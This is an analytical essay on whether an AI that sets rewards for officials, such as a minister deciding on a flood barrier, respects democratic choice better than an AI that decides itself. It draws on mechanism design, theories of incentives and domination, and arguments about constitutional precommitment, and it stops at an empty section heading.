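Tacchetti and colleagues note that an AI needs to know how people behave under a rule to design it well, but nobody can observe that until the rule exists. One solution is to start with a random rule, see how people respond, improve the rule and try again. In a common-fund game, this produced a rule more popular than strong human-designed alternatives after about seven cycles. Seven cycles would take 140 years if each one required 20 years to find out whether a flood barrier worked.

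Changing the rules more often would not necessarily help. In *LLM Economist*, a planner that changed taxes every 8 steps reached only about 62% of the best possible welfare, because workers had no time to adjust. With 128 steps between changes, it reached 90%. An AI could still learn faster from early signs, such as whether ministers start building, but it would learn only whether the reward had persuaded them and not how good the barriers were.

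Economists have suggested that small enough policy changes can escape the Lucas critique. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) explains that the public may take a long time to notice a modest change, and until then the old patterns still hold. A central bank might rely on this when it slightly adjusts interest rates, but a rule-setting AI cannot, because the minister has to notice a reward for it to motivate her to build anything.

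Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants who know their behaviour will help train a system may act differently to influence it. Ministers who expected the AI to raise the reward after enough refusals could turn down a good barrier to wait for a better offer. Their refusals would then reflect their hopes for a larger reward more than the condition of the ground under the barrier. A fixed reward would remove this temptation, but the AI would lose a way to correct its mistakes.

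### Knowledge the designer does not have

Friedrich Hayek, another economist, argued in 1945 that central planners could not run an economy well because the knowledge they need is scattered among many people. Much of it concerns particular places and moments, such as which machine is idle or which road floods first, and it changes before anyone can report it. This argument counts more against an AI that makes decisions than against one that sets rules, which lets the minister act on what she knows. But whoever writes the rule also needs knowledge, including what the rule should reward and how people might satisfy it without doing anything useful.

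The experiments provide little evidence of how an AI would cope with this. In Koster and colleagues' games, the AI could see exactly how much everybody had and how much they gave. The tax planner in the AI Economist had a slightly harder task because it could not see how skilled the agents were, but it still found good taxes. However, it had information that real tax offices lack, since it could see every trade and no agent could conceal its income.

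AI might also make scattered knowledge easier to collect. Tacchetti and colleagues describe auctions in which a bidder can submit a small neural network that represents how much she values each option, instead of naming a price for every one. Residents could use something similar to show how much protection they want at every point along a river. The designer would learn far more from this than from a vote for or against the barrier.

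It would not make them honest, because someone who expects her neighbours to pay for the barrier has a reason to exaggerate how much she needs it. Rules modelled on the second-price auction would reward honesty, but Tacchetti and colleagues note that such rules generally cannot also balance their budget. A government could accept a deficit or surplus in exchange for better information, but it would then have to defend that to voters as well as the cost of the barrier.

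More computing power helps least with preferences that people have not formed yet. If residents realise only at a meeting that the harbour matters more to them than the car park, an AI that surveyed them the week before would have designed its reward around the car park.

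## Whether changing incentives leaves democratic choice intact

Even a rule-setting AI that had information about the harbour would face a more basic challenge. Its defenders say that it overrides nobody, because the minister can always refuse the reward. Critics can reply that this freedom is only formal, because a machine that can predict her response and offer any reward can choose a decision first and then calculate the reward that will lead her to make it.

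### The price of a decision

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, calculate how much such a machine could achieve. They imagine an outsider who can influence a group of people only by promising payments, which people trust it to make. It can't change the rules, forbid any option, fine anyone or use force. The outsider can still bring about any outcome if the payments are large enough and it can see what people do. The price of an outcome is the total, across everyone, of the most each person could gain by being the only one to depart from it. Only the minister decides on the flood barrier, so its price is the 10 units she would lose by building.

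The outsider can sometimes change people's choices by promising payments it never has to make. Monderer and Tennenholtz show this with two users of a computer network, but the same method would work on ministers. Suppose two regional ministers each control half of the barrier. If both build, they share the credit and each gains 1 unit. A minister who builds alone loses 10, and one who does nothing gets 0. Each would build if she were sure the other would, but neither wants to risk building alone. The machine now promises 12 units to any minister who builds alone. Building is then better for each minister whatever the other does, so both build and the machine owes nothing. To restrain the machine, a cap would have to apply to the payments it promises, not just the ones it makes.

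### The same outcome from either machine

The critics can also appeal to the revelation principle, a theorem in economics. It implies that a machine could reproduce the result of any set of rules to which everyone responds as well as they can. The machine would ask people for their private information and then decide for them, without giving anyone a reason to lie. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), Allan Gibbard stated the first version in 1973 and Roger Myerson later developed the most general one.

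Suppose the minister knows whether the ground under the barrier is stable. Building on stable ground costs her 10 units, and building on unstable ground costs her 30, because of the scandal when the barrier cracks. A rule-setting AI offers her an immediate reward of 12 for building:

| What the minister knows | Her payoff if she builds | Her payoff if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The ground is stable | 12 − 10 = 2 | 0 |
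| The ground is unstable | 12 − 30 = −18 | 0 |

She therefore builds only on stable ground. A decision-making AI could instead ask her whether the ground is stable, then order the barrier and pay her 12 if she says yes, and do nothing if she says no. If voters blame her just as much for a barrier that the AI ordered, she faces the same four payoffs as before, so she tells the truth. The country gets the same barriers at the same cost.

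The general proof works the same way. The deciding machine collects everyone's information, calculates what each person would have done under the old rules, and carries out the result. Nobody can gain by lying to it, because anyone who could would also have gained by behaving differently under the old rules, and everyone was already doing the best they could under those rules.

A machine with the power to decide may still need to set incentives. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives the example of a seller who values an object at either $0 or $80 and a buyer who values it at either $20 or $100. Each value is equally likely, and each person knows only their own. A mediator asks for both values and, if the buyer's is higher, sets a price halfway between them. A seller whose true value is $0 can then expect a profit of $30 from reporting it honestly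 but $45 from claiming $80. Myerson's improved plan removes this incentive to lie, but only by calling off, in one case out of twelve, a sale that would have benefited both sides. Hidden effort causes a similar problem. A decision-making AI could order the barrier, but if it couldn't see how carefully the minister's staff checked the concrete, it would have to give them an incentive to check it carefully.

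A decision-making AI can compel people to take part, which a rule-setting AI may be unable to do. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a scheme for paying for shared projects that achieves the best possible outcome, but only if nobody can opt out. When a project needs everyone's voluntary agreement, the chance of funding it can fall towards zero as the group grows, even if everyone knows it could make them all better off. This may be why English villages drained their marshes much earlier than French villages, where drainage required unanimous agreement. People who value the right to refuse have to accept that it can prevent a country from building some good flood defences.

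The rule-setting AI therefore can't produce anything that a decision-making AI couldn't. If it is morally better, the reason must be something the theorem leaves out, such as who gives the order or what happens to someone who refuses.

### Who acts and who answers for it

If the AI only sets the rules, the minister still decides to build the barrier, so parliament can ask her why and voters can fairly remove her for it. If the AI makes the decision and she only answers a question about the soil, she has no decision to explain and has done nothing for which voters could fairly remove her.

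A decision-maker's choice is still her own if an AI predicted it, just as it would be if her friends had. The worry is that the AI controls her choice by arranging her circumstances to produce a particular answer.

Ruth Grant, a political scientist at Duke University, observes in *Ethics and Incentives* (2006) that incentives seem inherently ethical if they are a form of trade, because both sides agree. They look more suspect as a form of power, alongside coercion and persuasion, because some people use them to get others to do what they want. Bribery shows why agreement isn't enough to make an incentive ethical. In the CFA Institute's interview *Untangling the Ethics of Incentives* (2012), Grant points out that people generally consider whoever offers a bribe as guilty as whoever takes it.

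An incentive therefore leaves the minister responsible for the barrier, but someone must also be responsible for the reward. Voters can't remove an AI from office, so this has to be a parliament or a minister who adopted the rule and could have rejected it. If nobody had that power, nobody would be accountable for the rule the AI set.

### Room to refuse

Grant does not think having a choice is enough. In the Russell Sage Foundation's *An Interview with Ruth Grant*, she says that mice in a maze can also choose between left and right. What the minister would lose by refusing matters more than whether the law allows refusal.

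Suppose the minister cares about her career and also about whether the barrier is a good idea. Without a reward, the 10 units she would lose count against the barrier however good it is. A reward of about 44 units in year 20 is worth 10 to her today, so it cancels the loss and she can judge the barrier on its merits. A reward of 100 is worth about 22.7 today, which leaves her with a bias of 12.7 in favour of building. The smaller reward is easier to defend because it gives her more room for judgment than she had before. A minister who cared only about her career would build the barrier for any large enough reward, whatever its merits, but without the reward she would have rejected it for fear of losing votes, also without considering its merits.

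Grant is less worried about large sums as such, and asks whether it is legitimate to want people to do what the incentive rewards. Some people argue that offering the poor a lot of money to take part in medical research is coercive, but she notes that nobody would object if the research were a questionnaire. According to the Cato Institute's review of her book *Strings Attached*, she is most suspicious of incentives that lead people to act against their principles. In one case, researchers offered parents a place in a better institution for their children with intellectual disabilities if the children took part in a study that infected them with hepatitis.

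It seems fair to compensate the minister for her fear of losing votes, since that fear is not a principle. But a reward that could overcome her belief that the ground is unstable would fail Grant's test. The machine can't easily tell whether the fear or the belief is holding her back, which is a reason to cap the reward near the size of her political loss, even if the country could afford much more.

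Penalties leave less room for choice than rewards do. If the minister turns down a reward, she is where she started, but if the machine can cut her hospital budget, refusing makes her and her patients worse off. Technology can also make refusal impossible. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) compares laws to the banks of a river, within which people move as they like. People can still break the law and risk the punishment, but when they have to act through a computer system, they can refuse only if its designers have made that possible. If the treasury's software withheld all of the ministry's money until somebody signed a contract for the barrier, this would be an order to the minister, even if the software's makers called it an incentive.

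### Hidden rewards

Coeckelbergh (2020), in *AI for climate*, considers AI that "nudges" people towards greener behaviour by changing how their options are presented without removing any. For example, a supermarket might put products with a small carbon footprint where customers will notice them first. He accepts that this preserves freedom of choice, but objects that it bypasses people's ability to reason, because it influences them without their noticing. He admits that it is hard to know what to do if open argument fails.

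By this standard, an announced bonus for the minister is better than a nudge. The bonus gives her a selfish reason to act, but it doesn't depend on her failing to notice it. She can examine that reason, and her opponents can attack it in parliament.

Even small, evenly balanced rewards can strongly influence people's choices when they are arranged in secret. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe their winning entry in a contest to steer people toward one of two options. Each participant chose 100 times, and the algorithm had to place 25 one-cent rewards on each option, so neither was more valuable overall. The algorithm made the rewards on the target option appear in a regular pattern, which broke off whenever the participant tried the other option. It also placed many of the other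 option's rewards where participants were unlikely to find them. People chose the target option 69.8% of the time. Favoring it cost them money, since participants who divided their choices about evenly found 28 rewards on average and the rest found 24.6.

The best schedule that another team had fixed in advance was only about five percentage points less effective. So stopping the machine from adapting to each person might not be enough if the timing of its rewards remained secret. Ministers are unlikely to choose flood defences the way participants clicked for pennies, and Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an analysis which found that the average nudge has almost no effect after correcting for unpublished failures. But the contest shows that limiting the size of rewards is no substitute for publishing them, because a participant who knew where the rewards were could have collected them all.

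Secrecy may be even more tempting when several designers compete for influence over the same people, as a government, party donors and future employers might over a minister. *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025) shows that a designer can protect itself better against its rivals by privately telling people different things about how its rules work. This can also produce outcomes that standard rules can't, so the revelation principle needs a more complicated version in such cases.

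An incentive rule should be general as well as public. Offering each minister a different payment would save money, but it would also let the AI make its largest offers to whoever is resisting and buy off its critics one at a time.

### The benevolent master

All these limits could still depend on the AI's goodwill. It might offer modest, public rewards for years and still be free to change them at any time. The philosopher Philip Pettit would call this domination, being subject to a power that could interfere at will, even if it never does. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master lets the slave do what he wants, but the slave is not free, because he depends on the master staying kind.

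A machine that only gives rewards can still dominate people once they have come to rely on them. Suppose the minister builds the barrier in return for 44 units in year 20, and the machine can cancel the payment at any time. She then has two decades to worry that something she does will lose her the payment, and she might hesitate to criticise the machine's other rules. The delay ties her reward to long-term results, but it also prolongs her dependence.

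A benevolent rule-setter can therefore still dominate people. Binding the machine to a published test reduces the problem, because the minister's reward then depends on how the barrier performs and not on the machine's opinion of her. The test also makes the reward more believable, so the same design helps both freedom and effectiveness here. But whoever can rewrite the test now holds the power the machine had. For Pettit, power stops being dominating when the people subject to it control it, which includes being able to contest it.

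Opponents of the barrier should therefore be able to challenge the rule in court and campaign to repeal it. However, the risk of repeal means the reward must be larger to be effective. Guaranteeing payment for barriers already built would ease this problem. Voters could still abolish the reward for future ministers, but they could not cancel payments already owed.

Lazar rejects Pettit's standard because he thinks removing every possibility of interference is neither possible nor desirable. He asks instead how likely wrongful interference is. On his view, a machine with an excellent record threatens individual liberty much less than an erratic one. But he also values equality and collective self-determination, and the machine's good behavior does not secure either. If one party sets the terms on which everyone else acts, the others are not governing themselves, even if it treats them well.

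### Ministers, firms and voters

Incentives are easiest to defend when they apply to firms. A company has no right to an equal say in government, and it already makes most decisions by comparing costs and profits, so a carbon tax does not corrupt its motives. It can also pay the tax and carry on as before. Customers may end up paying the tax through higher prices, but people can object to it like any other tax as long as it applies to everyone and parliament can change it.

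Ministers are a harder case because they hold power on behalf of other people. Grant warns against incentives that lead professionals to neglect their duties to clients, and blames such incentives for some of the abuses in the American mortgage industry. A bonus for each barrier built would create a similar conflict between the minister's personal gain and duty to the public, which is another reason to reward the minister for results instead.

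The bonus might still affect the minister's character, which is one of Grant's three tests, along with purpose and voluntariness. Incentives can teach people to consider only what they stand to gain. They can also seem insulting, because they imply that nobody would do the right thing otherwise. Grant says that paying blood donors can reduce the number of people willing to give. A minister who was ready to lose her seat for the barrier might resent a bonus, and the public might stop believing that she had acted out of conviction. Grant advises checking that the problem is one of motivation before using an incentive. If voters would support the barrier once they heard about it, it would be better to tell them than to pay her.

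Incentives for voters are the hardest to defend. An election is meant to find out what citizens want for their society, and an AI that rewards them for voting a particular way defeats that purpose. Grant objects on similar grounds to plea bargaining, in which a defendant pleads guilty in return for a lighter sentence. Both sides agree to the deal, but Grant thinks it defeats the purpose of a trial, which is to establish the truth and give people the punishment they deserve. Rewarding voters also removes the main check on the AI. Voters can normally remove a minister who gives in to a bad incentive, but the AI could reward them for keeping her.

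The secret ballot gives some protection, because Monderer and Tennenholtz's outsider has to see what people do before paying them for it. The machine could get around this by paying a whole town if a majority voted for the barrier. That could be legitimate if the payment compensated residents for the view of the sea they would lose. The payment would be much harder to justify if its size depended on how many undecided voters the machine needed to win over. A carbon tax on petrol also affects voters, but it changes what they do as drivers and leaves them free to vote against the tax.

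### Officials who resist

The engineers, accountants and planners who help the minister build the barrier can all slow it down. Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that liberal democracy depends on officials being able to resist even an elected leader in this way. In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review in December 2025, he writes that officials protect the public against hasty or tyrannical government when they argue with their superiors, demand reasons and delay carrying out orders.

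Livermore uses the word "algocracy" for algorithms that support institutions still run by people. He uses "algoarchy" for what results when algorithms have removed the places where officials can resist, so that a few people at the top can direct the whole state without anyone objecting. Keeping people formally in charge does not prevent this, because isolated workers who click "approve" all day are no more of an obstacle than the software is. He thinks that even good algorithms carry this danger, and that their quality will make it harder to resist using them everywhere.

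His examples involve algorithms taking over decisions, as in Albania's plan to let an AI choose government suppliers. Incentives could remove resistance less visibly, because every official would keep her job and her legal powers. If the machine extended the minister's bonus to her whole department, an engineer who discovered soft clay under the site would lose money by reporting it, and so would the colleagues she told. The department would still hold meetings about the barrier, but nobody there would have an incentive to object.

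The machine's designers could avoid much of this by paying engineers and auditors the same regardless of what they reported, or by rewarding those who found real faults. That would protect technical objections better than moral ones, because it is much easier to check whether there is clay under a barrier than whether it is fair to sacrifice the harbour.

Resistance is not always good. An official who delays a contract to help a relative is resisting, and so, in a sense, is a minister who puts the barrier off to save her seat. Livermore's argument is strongest against governments that do too much too quickly, but governments that neglect long-term problems do too little. His argument gives a good reason against rewarding the officials who check a project, and a weaker one against rewarding the minister who has to start it.

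### The incentives that democracies already use

The best reply to these worries is that ministers have always had incentives. Voters reward some choices and punish others at elections. Parliaments set ministers' salaries, tax pollution and let people deduct gifts to charity. The American federal government offers states money for schools if they accept its conditions. If changing incentives overrode democratic choice, democracies would already be overriding it regularly.

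Grant would not put all of these in the same category. According to the Cato Institute's review, she uses "incentive" narrowly, to mean a deliberate offer of something extra, designed to make people choose differently. This definition excludes deserved pay and market prices, and the reviewer finds it too restrictive. Under it, a bonus for the barrier would count as an incentive, but a minister's ordinary salary would not.

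Loans from the International Monetary Fund are a closer precedent. The fund may require a government to cut its deficit, raise taxes or privatise industries before it lends, so an outside body is rewarding a whole government for its policies. Grant reached no clear verdict on whether such loans meet her tests, but found that twenty years of studies showed the conditions brought little or no benefit to economic growth. The reviewer sensibly replies that an incentive can fail without being unethical. But a government that urgently needs a loan can hardly refuse it, so these loans are a poor model for a reward that is supposed to leave the minister free.

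Existing incentives show that democracy is compatible with designed rewards, but who designs them may still matter. Voters can replace the parliament that sets a tax. Elections put more pressure on a minister than any bonus does, but that pressure comes from many people, none of whom controls it, and she can try to change their minds.

Her loss of 10 units is part of that pressure, so a reward that cancels it also cancels some of the voters' influence. This does little harm if they would punish her only because they noticed the cost of the barrier and never heard about the damage it would prevent. But they may know about that damage and still prefer to spend the money on hospitals. In that case, they use the loss to express their preference, and the machine would be rewarding her for ignoring it unless they had agreed to the reward beforehand.

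## Whether voters can bind themselves to a machine in advance

If voters had set up the reward themselves in advance, expecting that they would later punish the minister for building the barrier, the machine would be enforcing their own decision. For this reason, Simanowski compared an AI that enforces people's resolutions to an alarm clock.

He thinks people could install such an AI in stages. Those who believe they should live differently, but can't manage it, might first vote for a party that would impose bans on everyone, including them. If there were enough of them, they might later transfer the power to set limits from national politicians to a worldwide AI. He cites the European Union as a precedent, since its member states already let it set some economic, legal and ecological rules.

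But a member state can leave the Union, as Britain did in 2020, whereas Simanowski's AI might enforce people's decisions even against their will. That is why he calls installing it by democratic means "the political squaring of the circle". The AI would be a dictator only if voters couldn't dismiss it whenever its decisions hurt them, and then they would no longer have a democracy. An alarm clock avoids this problem because it wakes the person who set it, and she can turn it off, whereas voters who install the AI also impose it on everyone who voted against it.

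Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, suspected in 1979 that a dictatorship might handle an ecological crisis better than a democracy, since it could impose unpopular measures without needing votes. He was thinking of socialist states rather than machines. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) discusses his remarks on a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny", which might even have to deceive people for their own good. Some critics have called Jonas an eco-authoritarian. Dinneen replies that Jonas was issuing a warning, and hoped to frighten people into consuming less while they could still choose to. This may be too generous, because Jonas also wrote that the solution should come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary". *Phenomenology and Teleology* (Coyne, 2017) says that Jonas's later work moved towards a republican view of citizenship.

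Dinneen himself asks whether history contains a single well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny. Simanowski doubts that China is a model, because its government makes up for restrictions on freedom by promising more consumption. A benevolent machine might have better intentions than these governments, but Jonas's argument still would not give it a right to rule. In Simanowski's version the voters consent, so it matters how much their consent can justify.

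### Ulysses and his crew

People precommit when they bind themselves now so that they cannot easily act otherwise later. The standard example is Ulysses. He wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them not to release him until the ship had passed the Sirens, however much he begged.

The political theorist Jon Elster made the story famous among social scientists in 1979, but Spinoza had applied it to politics three centuries earlier. In a passage that Elster quotes in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Spinoza argues that judges who refuse a king's unlawful command are obeying his permanent decrees, just as the crew obeyed Ulysses by ignoring his pleas.

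Elster later lost confidence in the comparison. The historian Jens Arup Seip had told him that "in politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster wrote in *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000) that this was too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are mainly acts of self-binding. One person can have a calm self that makes plans and a tempted self that breaks them, but no group in a society can claim to be the calm self. The parliament that adopts a reward for flood defence may just have more members who favour flood defences, and they may want to bind people who prefer hospitals.

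He also doubted that a society could bind itself at all, because there is hardly anyone outside it to enforce the commitment. A machine might be able to enforce it. If it controlled the money and paid the minister automatically in year 20, it would bind voters more firmly than most constitutions do. But Ulysses told his crew to untie him once they had passed the Sirens' island. Voters would have to give the machine a similar instruction, and with climate change there is no point at which everybody will agree that the danger has passed.

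### One majority against another

The legal and political theorist Stephen Holmes gave the best-known defence of binding later voters in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988). He asks how a constitution can rest on the consent of the governed when it pre-empts the consent of later generations. He answers that people can't decide anything together until they have settled how to decide. If the voting rules were up for revision at every vote, no decision would last. Founders who make those rules hard to change therefore help later generations govern themselves. St. John explains in *Passions and Constraint*, a review of Holmes's 1995 book, that Holmes defends limits on majorities because they help democracy work, not because individual rights come first.

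The philosopher Jeremy Waldron replies that settling a procedure is not really precommitment, because majority voting rules out no particular decision, whereas Ulysses ruled out swimming to the island. On this view, Holmes's argument supports a law about how parliament should vote on flood defences, but gives much weaker support to a reward that pushes the minister towards one answer.

Waldron's main objection in *Precommitment and Disagreement* (Waldron, 1998) is that Ulysses was out of his mind when he begged for release, while a majority that wants to cancel the reward may be calm. It may have the same information as the majority that created the reward but weigh the barrier against hospitals differently. In that case, there is no reason to treat the first vote as the country's real will and the second as a temptation. In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, Waldron calls taking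 part in making the laws the "right of rights". If 51% of voters could bind the country, they could overrule a 60% majority ten years later.

He also objects that Ulysses gave his crew exact orders, whereas judges have to use their own judgment to interpret abstract principles. A machine that pays 44 units if the barrier prevents a stated amount of damage follows exact orders, as the crew did. But if parliament tells the machine to "promote the welfare of future citizens", it has to interpret that principle as a court would, and the voters who install it can't know what they have agreed to. A published test therefore meets this objection, though people can still disagree about whether the test should exist.

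Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, answers that these objections would also count against elected parliaments, which Waldron supports. A few hundred representatives can also outvote the opinion of most citizens, and they too use their own judgment. Kis argues that citizens can sensibly commit themselves to a procedure without expecting to go mad. They need good grounds to think it will produce better decisions than the alternatives, and they need to keep control by removing the officials or overruling their decisions. Eisgruber (2012), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, likewise thinks Waldron underestimates how complex the institutions of self-government are.

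Kis's explanation of why elected politicians need a check fits the flood minister well. A politician may give in to voters she believes are misinformed because she thinks her opponents would do more harm in office. But Kis uses this to justify courts that protect people's equal standing, and says that occasional mistakes in ordinary policy need not be a moral concern unless the losses are very large. A defender of the machine would have to show that neglecting the barrier wrongs later generations or causes them very large losses.

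Kis also imagines a voting machine that sometimes swaps the yes and no votes at random. All voters are treated equally, but using the machine insults them all, because voting for something can help to defeat it. A badly designed reward could have a similar effect. Suppose the machine offers a fixed reward worth 12 units to the minister today. If voters become angry enough to do her 15 units of harm, they can still stop the barrier. But if the machine raised the reward to match their anger, no amount of opposition would stop the barrier, and if it raised the reward by more than enough to offset their anger, protesting would help to get the barrier built. Voters who wanted to bind themselves without giving up their say should therefore fix the reward in advance.

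### The dilemma of repeal

If voters can easily cancel the scheme, the minister won't rely on it. If they can't, it may override them long after they have changed their minds. Keeping a way out also has a price. The minister's reward of about 44 units assumed a 2.5% risk of repeal each year, and a higher risk would raise it steeply:

| Yearly risk of repeal | Chance of surviving 20 years | Reward needed in year 20 | Its value to the country today, if paid |
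|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 60% | 44 | 24 |
| 5% | 36% | 74 | 41 |
| 10% | 12% | 218 | 121 |

The last column uses the country's discount rate of 3%. At a 10% risk of repeal, paying the reward would use up almost the whole net gain from the barrier. The country's average payment would be the same in every row, about 15 units in today's terms, because the larger rewards are less likely to survive. But at the 10% risk, voters in year 20 would see a bill for 218 units, payable to one retired politician, rather than this average.

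A large reward could therefore cause its own repeal. Suppose each unit promised adds a tenth of a percentage point to the yearly risk of repeal. A promise of 48 units then carries a risk of 4.8% a year and is worth about 6.8 units to the minister today. This is the most that any promise could be worth to her, because the added risk of repeal would outweigh the gain from a larger one, so no reward could make up for the 10 units she would lose.

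A decision-making AI has an unexpected advantage here, because its authority has to last only until the barrier is finished. If building takes four years, the AI has a 66% chance of keeping its authority that long, even at a 10% yearly risk of losing it. It would not have this advantage with a carbon tax, because voters would feel the cost every year and could cancel the tax at any time. For the rule-setting AI, paying its reward in year 5, based on forecasts, would reduce that reward to about 22 units at the same 10% risk.

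### Ways to be partly bound

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless parliament renews it. This respects later voters, because supporters have to win again instead of relying on inertia. But if the reward is due in year 20, a scheme that needs renewing in years 5, 10 and 15 has to survive three votes first. If each vote has an 80% chance of passing, and nobody can repeal the scheme in between, the minister needs a reward of about 52. If each vote has a 50% chance, she needs about 212. Some institutions do survive regular renewal. The British Parliament has to keep renewing the legislation that governs its armed forces, and the army has lasted for centuries, but soldiers have far more political support than a pension bonus for ministers would.

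Waldron's preferred remedy for panics is delay. Parliament could require a second vote after the next election before a repeal took effect. If half of all attempts failed at that second vote, a 10% risk of repeal would fall to 5%, and the reward the minister would need would fall from 218 to 74. Requiring four years' notice would help less, because it would protect her only against repeals in the last four years, and she would still need about 143. Under either rule, a majority that kept its opinion could still repeal, although a short-lived majority might lose its chance.

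A supermajority requirement can stop even a lasting majority. If parliament can adopt the scheme with 51% of the vote but needs 67% to repeal it, the earlier voters count for more than the later ones. Requiring 67% for both would be fairer, but it would make the scheme harder to adopt. Kis thinks constitutional amendments should be difficult, but not so difficult that a broad and lasting coalition can't pass one. That standard is better suited to protecting basic rights than to setting the exact size of a minister's bonus.

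The guarantee of payment for barriers already built is a more promising compromise. If the minister fully trusted it, the reward would stay at about 27 units however likely repeal was. Governments already make similar promises to lenders. Holmes (2012), in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, points out that a government with a reputation for repaying its debts can borrow more cheaply, so being bound serves its own interests. Later voters would inherit the barrier as well as the debt, and they could stop the scheme from creating more debts.

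The guarantee works less well for a decision-making AI. Its orders have no natural equivalent of a debt already earned, so there is no middle ground between letting later voters cancel the orders and preventing them from doing so.

### The precedent of central banks

Many democracies already let an independent central bank, which voters don't directly control, set interest rates. They do this because elected politicians may be tempted to cut rates before an election and leave the inflation for later.

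The economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries in 1993 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, apparently without slower growth or higher unemployment. But the correlation does not prove that independence lowered inflation. The economist Adam Posen argued that countries where powerful groups, especially in finance, oppose inflation tend to have both low inflation and independent banks. A law alone may not be enough to secure a bank's independence. Turkey's president dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021, and inflation there passed 80% in 2022. Independence does not guarantee low inflation either. British inflation reached 11% that year, when the Bank of England's target was 2%.

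So voters can delegate a decision without giving up democracy, at least while the arrangement has broad support. The comparison with central banks is weaker for a machine with a wide remit. A central bank has a few tools and a narrow mandate, and the public learns every month whether prices are rising too fast. The public wouldn't know for 20 years whether a machine had chosen the right flood defences, and a mandate to protect the future could cover almost anything a government does.

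Central banks also have human officers, who give reasons to parliament and can resign or lose their jobs. Politicians keep the power to intervene, too. In extreme economic circumstances, the British Treasury can direct monetary policy for up to three months if Parliament approves. The order is public, so a government that issues one has to defend it. A similar power over the machine would let ministers suspend new rewards in an emergency without letting them quietly cancel old ones.

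A central bank sets interest rates itself, so it is a better precedent for a narrow decision-making AI than for a rule-setting one. New Zealand's 1989 reform came closer to setting incentives, because it let the government dismiss the bank's governor for failing to meet agreed targets. But that incentive helped elected politicians control an unelected official, whereas the flood reward would use an unelected machine to influence an elected politician.

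### How much authority stays with the public

An override in emergencies leaves the public with some authority, but much less than the power to write the rule. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for such differences. Their Democracy Levels measure how much power over a set of decisions has moved from a "unilateral authority", such as an AI company, to a democratic process. If the agency running the machine is the unilateral authority, and a citizens' assembly is the democratic process, the levels might look like this for the flood reward:

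| Level | Who controls the reward |
|---|---|
| L0 | The agency and its machine set it alone |
| L1 | The assembly gives advice, which the agency interprets as it likes |
| L2 | The assembly writes a rule that applies unless the agency vetoes or amends it by an agreed procedure |
| L3 | The assembly's rule is binding, as long as it is feasible and within its remit |
| L4 | A set event, such as a fifth anniversary, automatically starts another binding review |
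| L5 | The public also controls when and how reviews happen, through a system of checks and balances |

The difference between L3 and L4 matters most for a scheme that lasts decades. At L3 the assembly's decision is final, but the agency can choose never to call another assembly, a choice it doesn't have at L4. Different parts of the scheme could also be at different levels. For example, the public might control the size of the reward at L4 but only advise on the method for estimating flood damage.

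Ovadya and colleagues warn that a higher level is not always better, because giving more power to an unrepresentative or poorly informed assembly may bind everyone to a bad decision. So they also assess the quality of the process, the public's trust in it, and whether the authority can really bind itself to the result.

The scale measures how much power the public gains from an authority that held it first. It was not made for the dilemma of repeal, in which parliament starts with the power and gives some of it away. It also barely accounts for how firmly one public may bind the next. Ovadya and colleagues note that an L3 decision could be binding for only two years. A decision binding for 50 years would be at the same level, though most of the people living under it by the end might never have voted on it.

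### People who are not yet born

Some of those people would have a stake in both the scheme and its repeal. Someone born a year after parliament adopted the reward would turn 18 in year 19, in time to help pay for it. She would have had no say in creating the scheme. She also would have had no say if voters had cancelled it in year 3 and the minister had then abandoned the barrier.

Thomas Jefferson thought one generation's laws should not bind the next. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, he calculated that every law should expire after 19 years, when a new generation would have become the majority. Under that rule, the minister's reward would lapse a year before it was due. Jefferson also thought a generation should not leave debts for the next one to pay, which would rule out guaranteed rewards even for barriers already built.

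Simanowski ends his essay with Immanuel Kant's remark that a man may postpone his own enlightenment, but violates the rights of later generations if he renounces it for them. Simanowski applies this to saving the climate. But in the essay Simanowski draws on, Kant also denied that one age may bind the next to its beliefs and prevent it from correcting them. That counts against a machine nobody can switch off, even if its goals are environmental.

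But refusing to bind anyone also constrains later generations. They can't undo a flood, and recovering a town from the sea is harder than repealing a reward or tearing down an unwanted barrier. This gives voters some reason to make commitments that keep options open for later generations, but a much weaker reason to give a machine permanent control over which options those generations may choose.

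Neither the founders nor later voters can simply claim to speak for the unborn. Voters in year 10 know more than the founders did about rising seas and are closer to the people the barrier will protect. But payment is also nearer for them, which gives them a selfish reason to decide that the founders were wrong. Guaranteeing only the rewards already earned limits what either group can do to the other. If the guarantee also covers the test for earning those rewards, and the test depends on results, the people of year 20 will owe the minister most if her barrier has served them well, and little or nothing if it has failed.

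## Whether citizens must be able to follow the machine's reasons

A guarantee that covers the test protects people only if they can read the test. Someone who turns 18 in year 19, just before the minister's 44 units fall due, will want to know what she is paying for. Under a rule-setting AI, parliament could show her the written requirements for the barrier. If a decision-making AI had ordered the barrier, officials might be able to tell her only that the machine's decisions are usually right.

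Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), argues that such an answer is not good enough, however often the machine is right. By "algocracy" he means a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do within that system. Officials may keep their posts and still sign every order. Danaher worries about opacity, because people may know that a system exists and approve of its purpose but be unable to follow its reasoning. He sets aside the more usual complaint that such systems gather personal data in secret.

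### Danaher's argument

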